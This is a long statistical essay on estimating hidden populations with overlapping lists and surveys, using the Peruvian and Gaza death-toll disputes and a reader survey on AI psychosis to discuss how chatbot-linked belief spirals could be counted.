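The example with 10,000 spirals has the same weakness. If there were 18,000 milder cases with a 0.5% chance of being on each list, instead of 9,000 with a 1% chance, each list would still contain 390 people. The overlap would be 90 instead of 91, but the true total would be 19,000. With 900,000 milder cases and a 0.01% chance, the list sizes and the overlap would still be about the same.

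Excluding people who are almost impossible to detect reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In another of Link's examples, every individual has at least a 5% chance of being found during six attempts. Two different distributions of detection chances still produce identical data, but one implies 22 unseen individuals for every 100 recorded and the other implies 15.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, replied to the 2003 paper that researchers can determine the total from the data if they assume one of the commonly used families of models. This is true but doesn't help much, because researchers rarely have grounds for preferring one family. They could estimate the total if they knew that chances of detection followed a beta distribution, but nobody knows that about belief spirals. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential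 issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, studied estimation without assuming a particular family. With one standard fitting method, the estimate approaches the highest lower bound that the data support, which may be below the true total.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao published a simple lower bound in 1987. It uses only f₁, the number of people on exactly one list, and f₂, the number on exactly two. For t lists:

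unseen cases ≥ ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

In the invented three-list data, 1,138 people are on exactly one list and 72 are on exactly two. The lower bound on unseen cases is (2/3) × 1,138² / 144, or 5,996. With the 1,216 recorded people, the total is at least about 7,200.

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains the reasoning. Suppose everyone has the same chance p of being on each of three lists. The share of people on no list is (1 − p)³, the share on exactly one is 3p(1 − p)², and the share on exactly two is 3p²(1 − p). Squaring the second share and dividing by three times the third gives the first, so the formula is exact. If p differs between people, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality guarantees that, apart from chance, the true number of unseen cases is at least as large as the formula's estimate.

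For the 10,000 spirals, Chao's formula gives a lower bound of 1,670, the same figure as the two-list estimate. This bound is correct but far below the true total, so reporting it as the likely total would be a serious mistake.

The minimum of 7,200 could also be too high. Its derivation allows some people to be more likely than others to be listed, but it assumes that each person has the same chance of appearing on every list. The invented lists differ in size, with 400, 300 and 600 people. If they were otherwise independent, this difference alone would make the formula overestimate the number of unseen cases by about 5%, or nearly 300 people.

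False cases distort the estimate more because they usually appear on only one list, which raises f₁, and the formula squares f₁. If a quarter of the 1,138 people were false cases, removing them would lower the minimum from 7,200 to about 4,300. Real cases can also inflate f₁ if a first detection prevents a second, as when a company bans an account and deletes its logs.

*A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation* (Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden, 2018) demonstrates the effect with 1,000 simulated people, half of whom could be detected only once. Chao's formula estimated that at least 2,434 people were unseen, but the true number was 186. Dutch police records of domestic violence in 2009 show a similar pattern, with 15,169 people identified once and 1,957 identified twice, perhaps because some offenders stop after their first contact with the police.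 A version of Chao's bound suited to these data gives a minimum of 117,577 hidden offenders.

Böhning and colleagues therefore ignore f₁ and use the people found two and three times. For the Dutch data, their bound is 48,527. In the invented lists, 72 people are on two lists and six are on all three, which implies at least 288 should be on exactly one. Using 288 instead of the actual 1,138 to estimate the unseen cases gives at least 384, for a total of at least 1,600. A researcher who suspects that being on one list often keeps people off the others should report this much lower minimum, although it depends heavily on the six people on all three lists.

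### Hidden migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean

If severe cases are easier to find, the unrecorded cases are milder on average, so researchers can't assume that those cases resemble the recorded ones. Zens and Sigman (2026) faced this problem in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, which estimated how many migrant deaths at sea went unrecorded. The Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the United Nations' migration agency, recorded 1,562 deadly incidents on this route between 2014 and 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. Some incidents killed one person, and the deadliest killed 1,022.

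Zens and Sigman sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. They count incidents and attach the number of deaths to each one as a "mark". Counting each death separately would have been misleading, because a report of a shipwreck normally covers all its victims. Their latent-class model gives each hidden group of incidents its own chances of being reported and its own spread of death counts. The groups stay the same, but their proportions can change between summer and winter and from year to year.

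The model estimates that sources reported slightly more than 60% of the smallest incidents and about 75% of large ones. The 95% intervals for the totals are 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. The database therefore contains 53% to 72% of the incidents and 62% to 81% of the deaths. The middle estimates imply about 11 deaths per unrecorded incident, compared with 16.5 per recorded one. Applying the average for recorded incidents to all incidents would give about 40,900 deaths instead of 35,521.

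Most of the results were similar when Zens and Sigman changed the lists, the time periods and the prior, but they acknowledge that the model still depends on untestable assumptions. All four lists come from one database, whose staff may not have recorded every source for an incident. Zens and Sigman think these gaps would probably make their estimate of hidden incidents too low, but in the simple two-list formula, missing sources reduce the overlap between the lists and make the estimated total too high.

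Researchers could treat the length of a belief spiral as a mark in the same way. If severe spirals in the example last 20 weeks on average and milder ones last two, the recorded cases would average about 15 weeks, but all 10,000 cases would average 3.8. Even if researchers estimated the number of people correctly, multiplying it by the recorded average would overstate the total time spent in spirals about fourfold.

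## Disputes over death tolls in Peru and Gaza

The fiercest arguments about multiple-systems estimation concern war deaths. In Peru, researchers disagreed for years over an official estimate, until a separate survey of victims settled part of the argument. In Gaza, a wartime household survey produced a total close to the one estimated from overlapping lists. Anyone who publishes an estimate of belief spirals can expect similar objections, and a spiral is much harder to define and verify than a death.

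### From 24,000 reports to 69,280 deaths in Peru

The Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, began fighting the Peruvian state in 1980, and the conflict lasted until about 2000. A Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up in 2001, received reports of about 24,000 people who had died or disappeared. It could identify 18,397 of them by their full names. Earlier death tolls, which did not account for unrecorded deaths, ranged from about 23,000 to 35,000.

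Ball, Asher and colleagues (2003), in *How many Peruvians have died?*, compared the commission's list with one from the national ombudsman's office and another that combined records from the Red Cross and several human rights groups. They kept only records with a first name and both surnames. Two teams matched the records independently and agreed on 94% of their decisions. The three lists contained 24,692 different people.

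| Lists | Killed by the state | Killed by the Shining Path | Other or unknown perpetrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,184 | 23 | 7 |
| Commission and human rights groups only | 627 | 105 | 34 |
| Commission and ombudsman only | 554 | 59 | 10 |
| Human rights groups and ombudsman only | 1,140 | 2 | 76 |
| Commission alone | 3,888 | 8,768 | 3,138 |
| Human rights groups alone | 2,532 | 251 | 571 |
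| Ombudsman alone | 1,639 | 35 | 49 |
| At least one list | 11,564 | 9,243 | 3,885 |

About 30% of the deaths attributed to the state are on more than one list, compared with 2% of those attributed to the Shining Path. During the conflict, human rights groups heard mainly from victims of the state and their families. They also concentrated on the state because it had signed international human rights agreements. Only the commission had a mandate to investigate killings by every side.

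The chance that anyone recorded a death also varied from place to place, so the researchers divided Peru into nearly 60 areas and made a separate estimate for each. In most areas, too few of the Shining Path's victims were on two lists for a direct estimate, so the researchers estimated the victims of the Shining Path and the state together, then subtracted their estimate for the state alone. They used the same method for a third category, which covered deaths caused by smaller armed groups, deaths in combat and deaths with unknown perpetrators. In each area, they chose among seven log-linear models and rejected any that fitted the counts very badly or suspiciously well.

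The estimated total was 69,280 deaths, nearly three times the recorded number, with a 95% interval of 61,007 to 77,552. The researchers attributed 31,331 deaths to the Shining Path, 20,458 to the state and 15,967 to the third group. These don't add up to 69,280 because the researchers estimated the total separately. The state was responsible for more of the recorded deaths than the Shining Path (47% against 37%), but for fewer of the estimated deaths (30% against 46%).

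Ball and colleagues checked their figure for Ayacucho, the worst-affected department, against two censuses. They started with the 503,392 residents in 1981, added 182,420 children born since then, and subtracted 47,136 ordinary deaths and 114,000 people who had moved away. This gave an expected population of 524,676 in 1993. The census that year counted 492,507 people, 32,169 fewer than expected. Their estimate of killings in those years was 24,237.

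They concluded that their estimate was a reasonable lower limit. The check is weaker than it looks because they had no migration figures for 1982 to 1987, when the violence was already severe. They assumed that a net 9,500 people left Ayacucho each year, but if about 12,200 did, nobody was missing.

### Rendon's objection

The economist Silvio Rendon thinks the subtraction was a serious mistake. In *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties*, Rendon (2012) imagines a researcher who traps many raccoons repeatedly and many possums only once. The researcher can't estimate the possums directly, so he merges the two species, estimates the combined population and subtracts the raccoons. Rendon argues that mixing animals with such different chances of recapture makes the possum estimate too high.

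The published overlap table has enough data to try this. The calculation below combines the ombudsman's and the human rights groups' records into one list and applies the two-list formula to the whole country.

| Victims of | On the commission's list | On the other lists | On both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 6,253 | 7,676 | 2,365 | 20,295 |
| The Shining Path | 8,955 | 475 | 187 | 22,747 |
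| Either | 15,208 | 8,151 | 2,552 | 48,574 |

Subtracting 20,295 from 48,574 leaves 28,279 victims of the Shining Path, 24% more than the direct estimate of 22,747. The merged lists overlap less than they should because the Shining Path's victims were relatively likely to be on the commission's list and very unlikely to be on the others. Rendon is therefore right about the direction of the error in this simple version. Ball and colleagues used small areas and models that allow for links between lists, which may or may not have reduced the error.

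He also objected to the third group. Hardly any of its victims were known to have been killed by someone outside the two main sides, so most were probably killed by unidentified members of the state forces or the Shining Path. It makes little sense to treat missing information about the perpetrator as a separate kind of perpetrator.

Rendon's 2012 paper used a different statistical model and made estimates only where the lists overlapped enough. It put the total at around 28,000 deaths, 60% of them by the state. His 2019 paper, *Capturing correctly*, raised the total to 48,000 and again found that the state had killed more people than the Shining Path. This time, Rendon estimated the Shining Path's killings directly in the nine areas with enough data and extrapolated to the rest, as Ball explains in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*. His main estimate for the Shining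 Path was 18,341 killings, with a 95% interval of 15,637 to 21,045.

### The killings already on record

New data became available after the commission's report. Between 2001 and 2006, a Peruvian ministry ran its own survey of the war's victims and published their names. Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2020), in *Supplemental Materials to “Reality and risk”*, extracted about 51,000 names from the ministry's files, many of them duplicates, and reduced these to 20,468 people. They then matched these people to the lists from 2003.

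The ministry's survey included many killings by the Shining Path that were missing from all the earlier lists. *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), a post by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports the combined count both with and without victims whose perpetrator was unknown. To include these victims, the analysts used a statistical model to assign each death to the most plausible perpetrator, as Rendon had done for his main estimate.

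| Killings by the Shining Path | Rendon's estimate of the total | Documented killings |
|---|---|---|
| Without assigning unknown perpetrators | 15,089 | 17,687 |
| After assigning unknown perpetrators | 18,341 | 19,636 |

In both rows, the estimate of all killings is lower than the number already documented. Rendon wrote in a rejoinder that the new figure of 17,687 was much closer to his 18,341 than to the original 31,331. But 17,687 counts only documented killings, so the true number can't be lower and could be far higher. He was also comparing a count from the first row with an estimate from the second.

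In his rejoinder, he makes a better point about uncertainty, which is that his estimate has a range and 17,687 lies well inside it. The documented count of 19,636 does too, so it rules out only the part of the range below that number. That leaves room for at most about 1,400 undocumented killings.

The overlap between the old and new lists makes even that upper end hard to believe. The lists from 2003 contain 10,634 of the Shining Path's victims, and the ministry's survey recorded 4,340 of them, or 41%. It also recorded 9,002 victims who were not on the earlier lists. If the true total were 21,045, the survey would have found 86% of the victims missing from the earlier lists but only 41% of those already on them, an odds ratio of about 0.11. Some families who had testified to the commission may have seen little point in repeating their testimony to the ministry, but a difference of that size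 would be extraordinary.

If the original estimate of 31,331 were right, the survey would have found 43% of the previously missing victims, nearly the same share as for the others. The two-list formula gives 32,691. HRDAG warns against relying on this figure because the data collections were not independent and some deaths were easier to find than others. If the same deaths were easier to find in both collections, the true number would be higher.

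Missed matches could make the documented count too high. The count would fall from 19,636 to 18,341 only if the analysts had missed 1,295 matches, equal to 30% of the 4,340 they found. That is possible, because Quechua surnames often have several spellings, and two teams that matched lists of Iraqi deaths got very different results. However, Manrique-Vallier and Ball matched aggressively enough to find 619 duplicates that the ministry had overlooked. Even with 1,295 more matches, Rendon's main estimate would be right only if every killing by the Shining Path had been documented.

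### The nine areas and the negative counts

Ball also argues that Rendon's nine areas are unrepresentative. They are the areas where organisations other than the commission recorded enough of the Shining Path's victims, so documentation there was probably better than elsewhere. Extrapolating from them would then underestimate unseen deaths in poorly documented places.

Rendon responds that the nine areas contain 44% of the Shining Path's recorded victims and cover five of the country's seven regions. But a large sample doesn't show whether documentation was equally good outside it. In a more direct test against the ministry's data, Rendon's estimate was below the number of documented killings in five of the nine areas, so the direct method had failed even in the places best suited to it. The commission's estimate was not below the documented number in any of the nine.

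Manrique-Vallier and Ball also simulated both methods in these areas. The direct method had larger errors in three areas whatever the true number was, and in three more if the true number exceeded the documented one by more than 30%. Rendon calls this circular, since a method that produces large estimates will do well if the true number is large. His objection is fair only for the three areas where the result depends on the true number.

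His strongest criticism is of the subtraction itself. When applied to each row of the overlap table, and not just to the total, the method predicts how many of the Shining Path's victims should be on each combination of lists. In 26 of the 58 areas he examined, at least one of these predictions was negative. In 14 areas the model reproduced the counts perfectly, which suggests it had fitted chance variation. By his count, only one area met the commission's own standards.

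If both models are correct, the difference between two good estimates is also a good estimate when there is enough data, as the defence argues. But a negative number of victims is evidence that at least one model is wrong. In a few cases, subtraction gave the original team a negative total or one below the documented number, so they switched to the next-best model or used the documented number instead.

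### The 2019 reanalysis

Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, redid the estimate using the ministry's data and all the earlier lists, which together name 34,962 people. The new data include enough of the Shining Path's victims to estimate their number directly instead of by subtraction. The researchers used latent-class models, which allow for hidden groups, and in the same calculation assigned responsibility for deaths where the perpetrator was unknown.

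Three researchers divided Peru into 26 areas to estimate the war's death toll. One chose the boundaries from his knowledge of the war, while the other two ran the calculations and kept the results from him so that the totals couldn't influence his choice. The map matters a great deal, since an early version of the estimate with no geographical division gave 80,562 deaths, with an interval of 67,470 to 111,808.

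The result also depends on the prior, the model's starting probabilities. In most areas, the "diffuse" prior gives equal weight to every possible chance that a death was recorded, while the "conservative" prior gives more weight to higher chances, and therefore to fewer unseen deaths.

| Prior | Shining Path | State | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 33,736 | 22,331 | 58,234 (56,741 to 61,289) |
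| Diffuse | 34,267 | 29,391 | 65,958 (61,462 to 75,387) |

The two 95% intervals for all deaths don't overlap, although they come from the same people, lists and type of model. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty about which prior to use. In three areas where many lists had nobody in common, the diffuse prior let the estimated total grow without limit, so the researchers replaced it with a more informative one.

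The three researchers recommend the conservative figure of 58,234, which is below the commission's original interval and almost exactly halfway between Rendon's 48,000 and the original 69,280. All three had worked on the 2003 study, so their agreement with its main conclusions is not independent support. But they published a lower total than the one they had defended, and they describe their earlier solutions as mostly ad hoc.

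Rendon's criticism of the method is therefore still valid, as is his objection to treating unknown perpetrators as a separate group, which HRDAG accepts. However, his estimates for the Shining Path do not hold up. His 2012 total of 28,000 is also impossible unless the records were matched very poorly, because the lists now name nearly 7,000 more people. Nobody has ruled out a total of 48,000 deaths, but if the Shining Path killed more than 30,000 people, that total would include fewer than 18,000 other deaths, and the lists already name about 12,900 people whom the state killed.

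The commission's most controversial finding, that the Shining Path killed more people than the state, now looks likely. Assuming the model is right, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues put the probability at nearly 100% with the conservative prior and 90% with the diffuse one. The second figure is lower entirely because the diffuse prior gives a more uncertain estimate of the state's victims, who had seemed the better-documented group.

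### Three lists of deaths in Gaza

The Gaza Ministry of Health publishes counts of the dead in Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. According to *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, some critics argue that the counts are too low because they leave out indirect deaths and people missing under rubble, while others suspect the ministry of inflating them. Recent studies have found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

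Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, estimated how many people had died of injuries by 30 June 2024. They used three lists of deaths, drawn from the ministry's hospital records, an online survey in which people reported deaths to the ministry, and obituaries on social media. They matched people across the lists and filled in missing details statistically. They then averaged the results of several models that allowed for different links between the lists and for characteristics that affect a person's chance of being listed.

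The average estimate was 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, according to LSHTM's *Gaza*, a statement from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. If the estimate is right, the official count missed 41% of the deaths. The average hides some differences between the plausible models, whose individual intervals ranged from 47,457 to 88,332.

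Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, object that two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the estimate isn't fully independent of the official figures. If the ministry had added names of people who were alive or had died of illness, those false cases would raise the estimate as well as the count, even if none appeared in an obituary.

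The other concern is that the lists may not be independent, even if every name is genuine. Families may have used the online survey mainly for relatives who had never reached a hospital, which would tend to make the estimate too high. If people who had contact with the ministry were more likely to be on both of its lists, the estimate would tend to be too low. With three lists, researchers can allow for a link between the ministry's two, but they still have to assume that the link is equally strong among people with and without an obituary.

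### The household survey

Spagat and colleagues used a household survey instead of overlapping lists. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, ten two-person teams interviewed 2,000 households in 200 locations across the parts of Gaza they could reach. They asked an adult in each household to name everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023 before asking what had happened to each person. Naming the members first makes it harder to add a cousin or neighbour who has died. Such additions could lead several households to report the same death. Only 58 of the 2,058 eligible households refused to take part.

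Fighting and movement restrictions kept the survey teams out of northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah. Most residents of these places had fled to areas the teams could enter, so the researchers sampled displaced families from each place who were living in tents and public buildings. They weighted the answers to match the pre-war population by age, sex, home area and household size, and also weighted them by type of dwelling at the time of the survey.

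The households had contained 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. After weighting, this gave an estimate of 75,200 violent deaths (95% interval 63,600 to 86,800), or about 3.4% of Gaza's pre-war population. The ministry had reported about 49,090 violent deaths by then, 34.7% fewer than the estimate. The survey also covered non-violent deaths, which the lists leave out, and found 8,540 more of them than expected without the war, with an interval of 4,540 to 12,500.

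The estimate of violent deaths depends partly on a few places with very high losses. One team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and leaving out its interviews lowers the estimate to 64,100. The researchers found that this team had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that prioritized bereaved families. They also found that its results were similar with and without a supervisor present. Without weighting, the estimate would have been 85,200.

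Other errors probably make the figure too low. The survey could not include a household if everyone in it had died. It also missed people who had stayed in the inaccessible areas, and higher mortality there could raise the estimate by 7% to 27%. The researchers counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

### How closely the two estimates agree

The survey's estimate of 75,200 deaths covers six more months of war than the 64,260 estimated from the three lists, so comparing them directly would be misleading. If the ministry missed the same share of deaths throughout, its counts can be used to adjust the estimates to the same date.

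| | To 30 June 2024 | To 5 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's count | 37,877 | 49,090 |
| Overlapping lists | 64,260 | about 83,300 |
| Household survey | about 58,000 | 75,200 |

The figures beginning with "about" multiply the ministry's count by the ratio that each study found. On either date, the estimate from the lists is about 11% higher than the survey's, and each adjusted figure falls within the other study's 95% interval. The ministry may have become better or worse at recording deaths over those six months, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller. (Spagat and colleagues put the undercount in the earlier study at 39.1%, slightly less than 41%, which would narrow the gap a little.)

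The two studies also agree fairly well on the age and sex of the dead. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2% of violent deaths in the survey, 54.0% in the ministry's reports, and 59.1% of the deaths with a recorded age and sex in the study by Jamaluddine and colleagues.

This agreement is good evidence that the official count was too low, because invented deaths on a list would not affect a household survey. It is weaker evidence for an exact total, since both intervals are more than 20,000 deaths wide. The two methods may also miss some of the same people. If an airstrike killed an entire family, the interviewers had nobody to question, and there may have been no close relative to report the deaths online or write an obituary.

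### Lessons for estimating belief spirals

Researchers who estimate belief spirals should publish the full overlap table. Peru's table made it possible to test the subtraction with a few lines of arithmetic, and shows how little information there was about the Shining Path. Privacy rules could prevent full publication. The Danish psychiatric researchers withheld every count below five. Under that rule, Peru's table would have omitted the number of victims known only to the ombudsman and the human rights groups, because there were only two. Researchers should agree on an exception with the authorities before collecting the data, or give the small counts to an outside statistician.

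Researchers should also report the estimate from each plausible model alongside any average or preferred figure. In the invented data on belief spirals, the model that treats the lists as independent estimates 6,292 cases, while the model with a term for every pair of lists estimates 23,014. A reader who sees only one of these estimates, with a narrow interval, will think that researchers know far more than they do. In Peru, two priors also led to different estimates, even with much richer data. Anthropologists, clinicians or support workers who know how people end up on each list can sometimes explain why one model is more believable, but only if they can see the alternatives.

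Any report of these figures should label documented and estimated cases separately. The hypothetical lists document 1,216 people, so if all of them are real cases, every estimate of the total must be at least that high. Rendon's comparison of 17,687 with 18,341 shows how easily even a specialist can treat a minimum as a rival estimate. For belief spirals, the minimum itself would be open to challenge. If a quarter of the 1,216 people did not meet the case definition, the minimum would fall to 912. A growing register would therefore be a fair test of an earlier estimate only if somebody had checked its entries.

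Disputes over responsibility will probably be worse than disputes over totals. The 2019 estimates of all deaths in Peru range from 48,000 to 65,958, a difference of 37%. The estimates of killings by the Shining Path range from 18,341 to 34,267, a difference of 87%, and the two sides disagree about which perpetrator killed more people. Dividing a total into groups leaves fewer people in each group who appear on more than one list, and the lists usually cover some groups better than others.

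The same could happen with chatbots. If one company shares its list of flagged users and its main competitor refuses, cases involving the first company's chatbot can appear on three lists, but those involving the competitor's can appear only on the register and the clinic list. The first company would have more documented cases and might seem to have the more dangerous product, much as Peru's state accounted for over 90% of the documented deaths before the commission began its work. Some records wouldn't name a chatbot. Researchers should treat the chatbot's identity in these cases as missing information, not as "other", and show how the comparison between companies changes under different assumptions about them.

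An independent check should use a different source of information and preferably different researchers, as the Gaza survey did. The Peruvian reanalysis used better data and models than the original, but it relied on the same kind of evidence and involved three of the same researchers. For belief spirals, a team with no access to the lists could interview a random sample of adults and publish its case definition and planned analysis in advance. It would need far more interviews than the Gaza survey, which found that about 4% of the people in the sampled households had died violently. If 5,000 of a country's 10 million adults had a spiral in a year, a sample of 9,729 adults would include about five of them.

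### Where the comparison with deaths fails

A death is permanent and happens on a particular day, so researchers who start work years later can still count a fixed population, and evidence can keep accumulating. In Peru, the number of documented victims rose from 24,692 to 34,962 as a new survey reached people earlier projects had missed. A belief spiral has no clear first day, and evidence of it may disappear when someone deletes their chat history or no longer wants to remember what they believed.

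Relatives nearly always know that a member of their household has died, but they may not know that one of them is convinced of a secret breakthrough, and that person may sincerely deny that anything is wrong. A Gaza-style interview with one adult per household would miss most such cases. Two careful clinicians could also disagree about whether an ordinary belief spiral meets the case definition. War deaths are usually easier to classify, with exceptions such as Gaza's missing people or a patient who dies because a hospital has no power.

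Families also often want the names of their dead on the record. Ball and colleagues could discard every record without a first name and two surnames and still have enough left to match. The same rule would exclude almost everyone in a support group whose members use nicknames.

Attributing an illness to a chatbot is also a different kind of problem from identifying a killer in Peru. When a Peruvian record doesn't name the perpetrator, a new witness may be able to say who killed the victim. A complete chat log can show which chatbot a person used and what it wrote, but no witness can report whether that person would have become ill without it.

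## Checks from surveys that do not use overlapping lists

Researchers can estimate how many people have had a belief spiral by asking survey respondents about themselves, or about how many affected people they know. Neither method requires matching names across lists. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog about the people they knew, and estimated that about 1 person in 8,000 had shown signs of AI psychosis.

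### The network scale-up method

After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, researchers asked people around the city how many of the dead they had known. Laga, Bao and Niu (2020), in *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method*, trace the method to this work. It assumes that the people someone knows are, on average, a fair sample of the population:

share of population affected ≈ cases respondents know / people respondents know

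Each interview then covers perhaps 150 people instead of one. In the invented country with 10 million adults and 5,000 cases, a random sample of 10,000 adults would contain about five cases, but its members would know roughly 750 cases.

Few people can say how many people they know, so researchers usually estimate this number from groups of known size, as *Improving the Network Scale-Up Estimator* explains. If certain groups make up 2% of the population according to the census, and a respondent knows three of their members, the respondent probably knows about 150 people.

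Respondents also have to know which of their acquaintances are cases. Laga and colleagues cite interviews in which people with HIV reported that only 49% of their relatives knew they had it. If only 20% of acquaintances know about a belief spiral, the 10,000 respondents will report 150 cases instead of 750, and the estimated total will be 1,000 instead of 5,000. Dividing the estimate by 20% corrects this, if researchers can find out what that percentage is.

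In *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, Feehan and Salganik (2014) propose asking the cases themselves. An interviewer might ask a drug user how many widowers he knows, and how many of them know that he injects drugs. Researchers can use answers about several such groups to estimate how many people would report a typical case. In the invented country, if a survey of one adult in 1,000 produces 150 reports, surveying every adult would produce about 150,000. If 30 people would report each case, there are 5,000 cases. This method also allows for cases with few acquaintances, whom surveys would otherwise undercount.

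For belief spirals, recovered members of a support group could answer these questions. They are probably more open about their spirals than others who have had one, so their answers would overstate how visible spirals are and make the estimated total too low.

The correction doesn't account for respondents who mistakenly report friends who aren't cases. Feehan and Salganik point out that earlier work on the method seems to have ignored such reports. People also tend to overestimate how many members of small groups they know, according to Laga and colleagues, and people in belief spirals are a very small group.

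### The Astral Codex Ten survey

Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes Alexander's survey. He didn't reveal the topic in advance, so that readers with a story to tell would be no likelier than others to take part, and he received 4,156 responses. He asked whether anyone "close to you" had shown signs of AI psychosis, meaning the respondents themselves, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends. About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed 50 relatives and co-workers for each respondent, in addition to the 100 friends:

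4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

He treated this as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

To test the method, he also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael. The survey gave 0.3% for twins, against a known rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3% in the United States. Both survey figures are slightly low, which suggests that respondents had fewer than the assumed 150 people in mind: about 113 each based on the twins, or 138 based on the Michaels. Those numbers would put the rate of AI psychosis between 1 in 6,100 and 1 in 7,500, so assuming 150 made little difference if respondents thought of the same circle for every question.

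Respondents described 66 of the cases clearly enough for Alexander to classify. He excluded six that didn't seem psychotic, such as those of people who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner, and sorted the other 60.

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| An earlier diagnosis of a psychotic illness, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a risk factor such as drug use, post-traumatic stress disorder or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
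| No known risk factor, and odd beliefs in someone who remained mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and apparent clinical psychosis | 6 |

The six newly psychotic people are 10% of the 60, so Alexander put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year. His rule excludes more people than a rule that excludes only those with earlier psychosis or mania. Ms. A, who had a history of depression and anxiety and took a prescription stimulant, would probably have been among the 19 with risk factors. If all 19 had become clinically psychotic, counting them too would raise the rate to about 1 in 21,000. The strict rate could also be too high, because respondents volunteered what they knew of a friend's history, and some of the six may have had an earlier illness that the respondent had never heard about.

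### How reliable the reader survey is

Chance is a minor problem for the loose rate. If one survey produced 77 reports, repeated surveys of the same size would mostly produce between about 60 and 95, or between 1 in 10,300 and 1 in 6,500. The strict rate is based on six people, so it could vary by chance alone from about 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 40,000.

Friends who don't know about a spiral could cause a much larger error. Alexander accepts that his figure covers only psychosis severe enough for friends to notice. Checking against twins and Michaels can't reveal this error, because most people know their friends' names. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) hints at how large it might be. Of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project that the paper analyses, 90 came from someone other than the affected person. Partners, parents and other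 close relatives wrote 67 of the 90, and friends wrote only eight. Friends may be less likely to know about a spiral, or just less motivated to fill in a form. Two-thirds of the 150 contacts in Alexander's calculation are friends, so if only relatives and co-workers ever noticed a spiral, the rate would be about 1 in 2,700.

Isolation would lower the count further, because someone who has withdrawn from other people is less likely to be among anybody's 100 closest friends. More than half of the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied mention social isolation.

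Other errors would make the rate too high. People don't keep a list of their 100 closest friends, so a respondent who remembers a dramatic case may include it even if the person is a distant acquaintance. They have no similar reason to include a distant acquaintance called Michael. If respondents mentioned any case among 600 acquaintances instead of their 100 closest friends, the true rate would be about 1 in 32,000. *Estimating population size using the network scale up method* (2013) also found that researchers can correct for faulty recall only if some of the known groups are smaller than the unknown group and some are larger, but the twins and Michaels are 30 to 100 times as common as the reported cases. A better check would ask about something as rare and memorable as a psychotic episode.

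Mistaken or joking answers could also distort the estimate. If 1% of the 4,156 respondents invented a case, 42 of the 77 reports would be false. The 66 clear descriptions are some reassurance, but a respondent could describe a friend's odd behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the chatbot's part in it.

The period is also uncertain, because the question as Alexander reports it had no time limit and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. If the 77 cases had occurred over two years, the yearly rate would be 1 in 16,000. Many were also not new illnesses, since 19 of the 60 people already had a psychotic disorder.

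Alexander's readers are unusually interested in AI, so they may know more heavy users, but they are also richer, more educated and better informed about how chatbots work. He thinks these differences roughly cancel out, and that readers' friends are probably less unusual than the readers. He found no difference between Americans and others. His assumptions are reasonable guesses, but the calibration questions can't test them, because people who like AI presumably know as many people named Michael as anyone else.

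He need not worry that two readers may have reported the same person. That person is also counted twice among the readers' contacts, so the duplicate adds to both the numerator and the denominator. Shared cases make the estimate more uncertain but do not bias it upward or downward.

Alexander offers the figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it may be slightly less accurate than that. The survey is more useful for ruling out very high rates. If 1 in 100 of the respondents' contacts had shown obvious signs of AI psychosis, there should have been about 6,000 reports instead of 77. The survey provides little information about people who believe for two weeks that they have made a breakthrough in physics and tell nobody.

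### Asking people about themselves

Surveys that ask people directly need very large samples when the group is small and stigmatised. *Network Scale-Up Correction Factors for Population Size Estimation* makes this point about people who inject drugs in Iran. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 people would contain about ten cases. If 1% of the others said yes by mistake or as a joke, they would add about 1,000 false cases, and 99% of the positive answers would be wrong.

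Subtracting the expected false answers doesn't help, because nobody could know their rate precisely enough. A researcher who subtracted 1% when the real rate was 0.99% would conclude that there were no cases. Interviewing everyone who said yes would be better. That is feasible with about 1,000 people, and reading their chat logs would expose most of the jokes and misunderstandings. But ten cases is a small number, so chance could easily make the count anything from five to 18.

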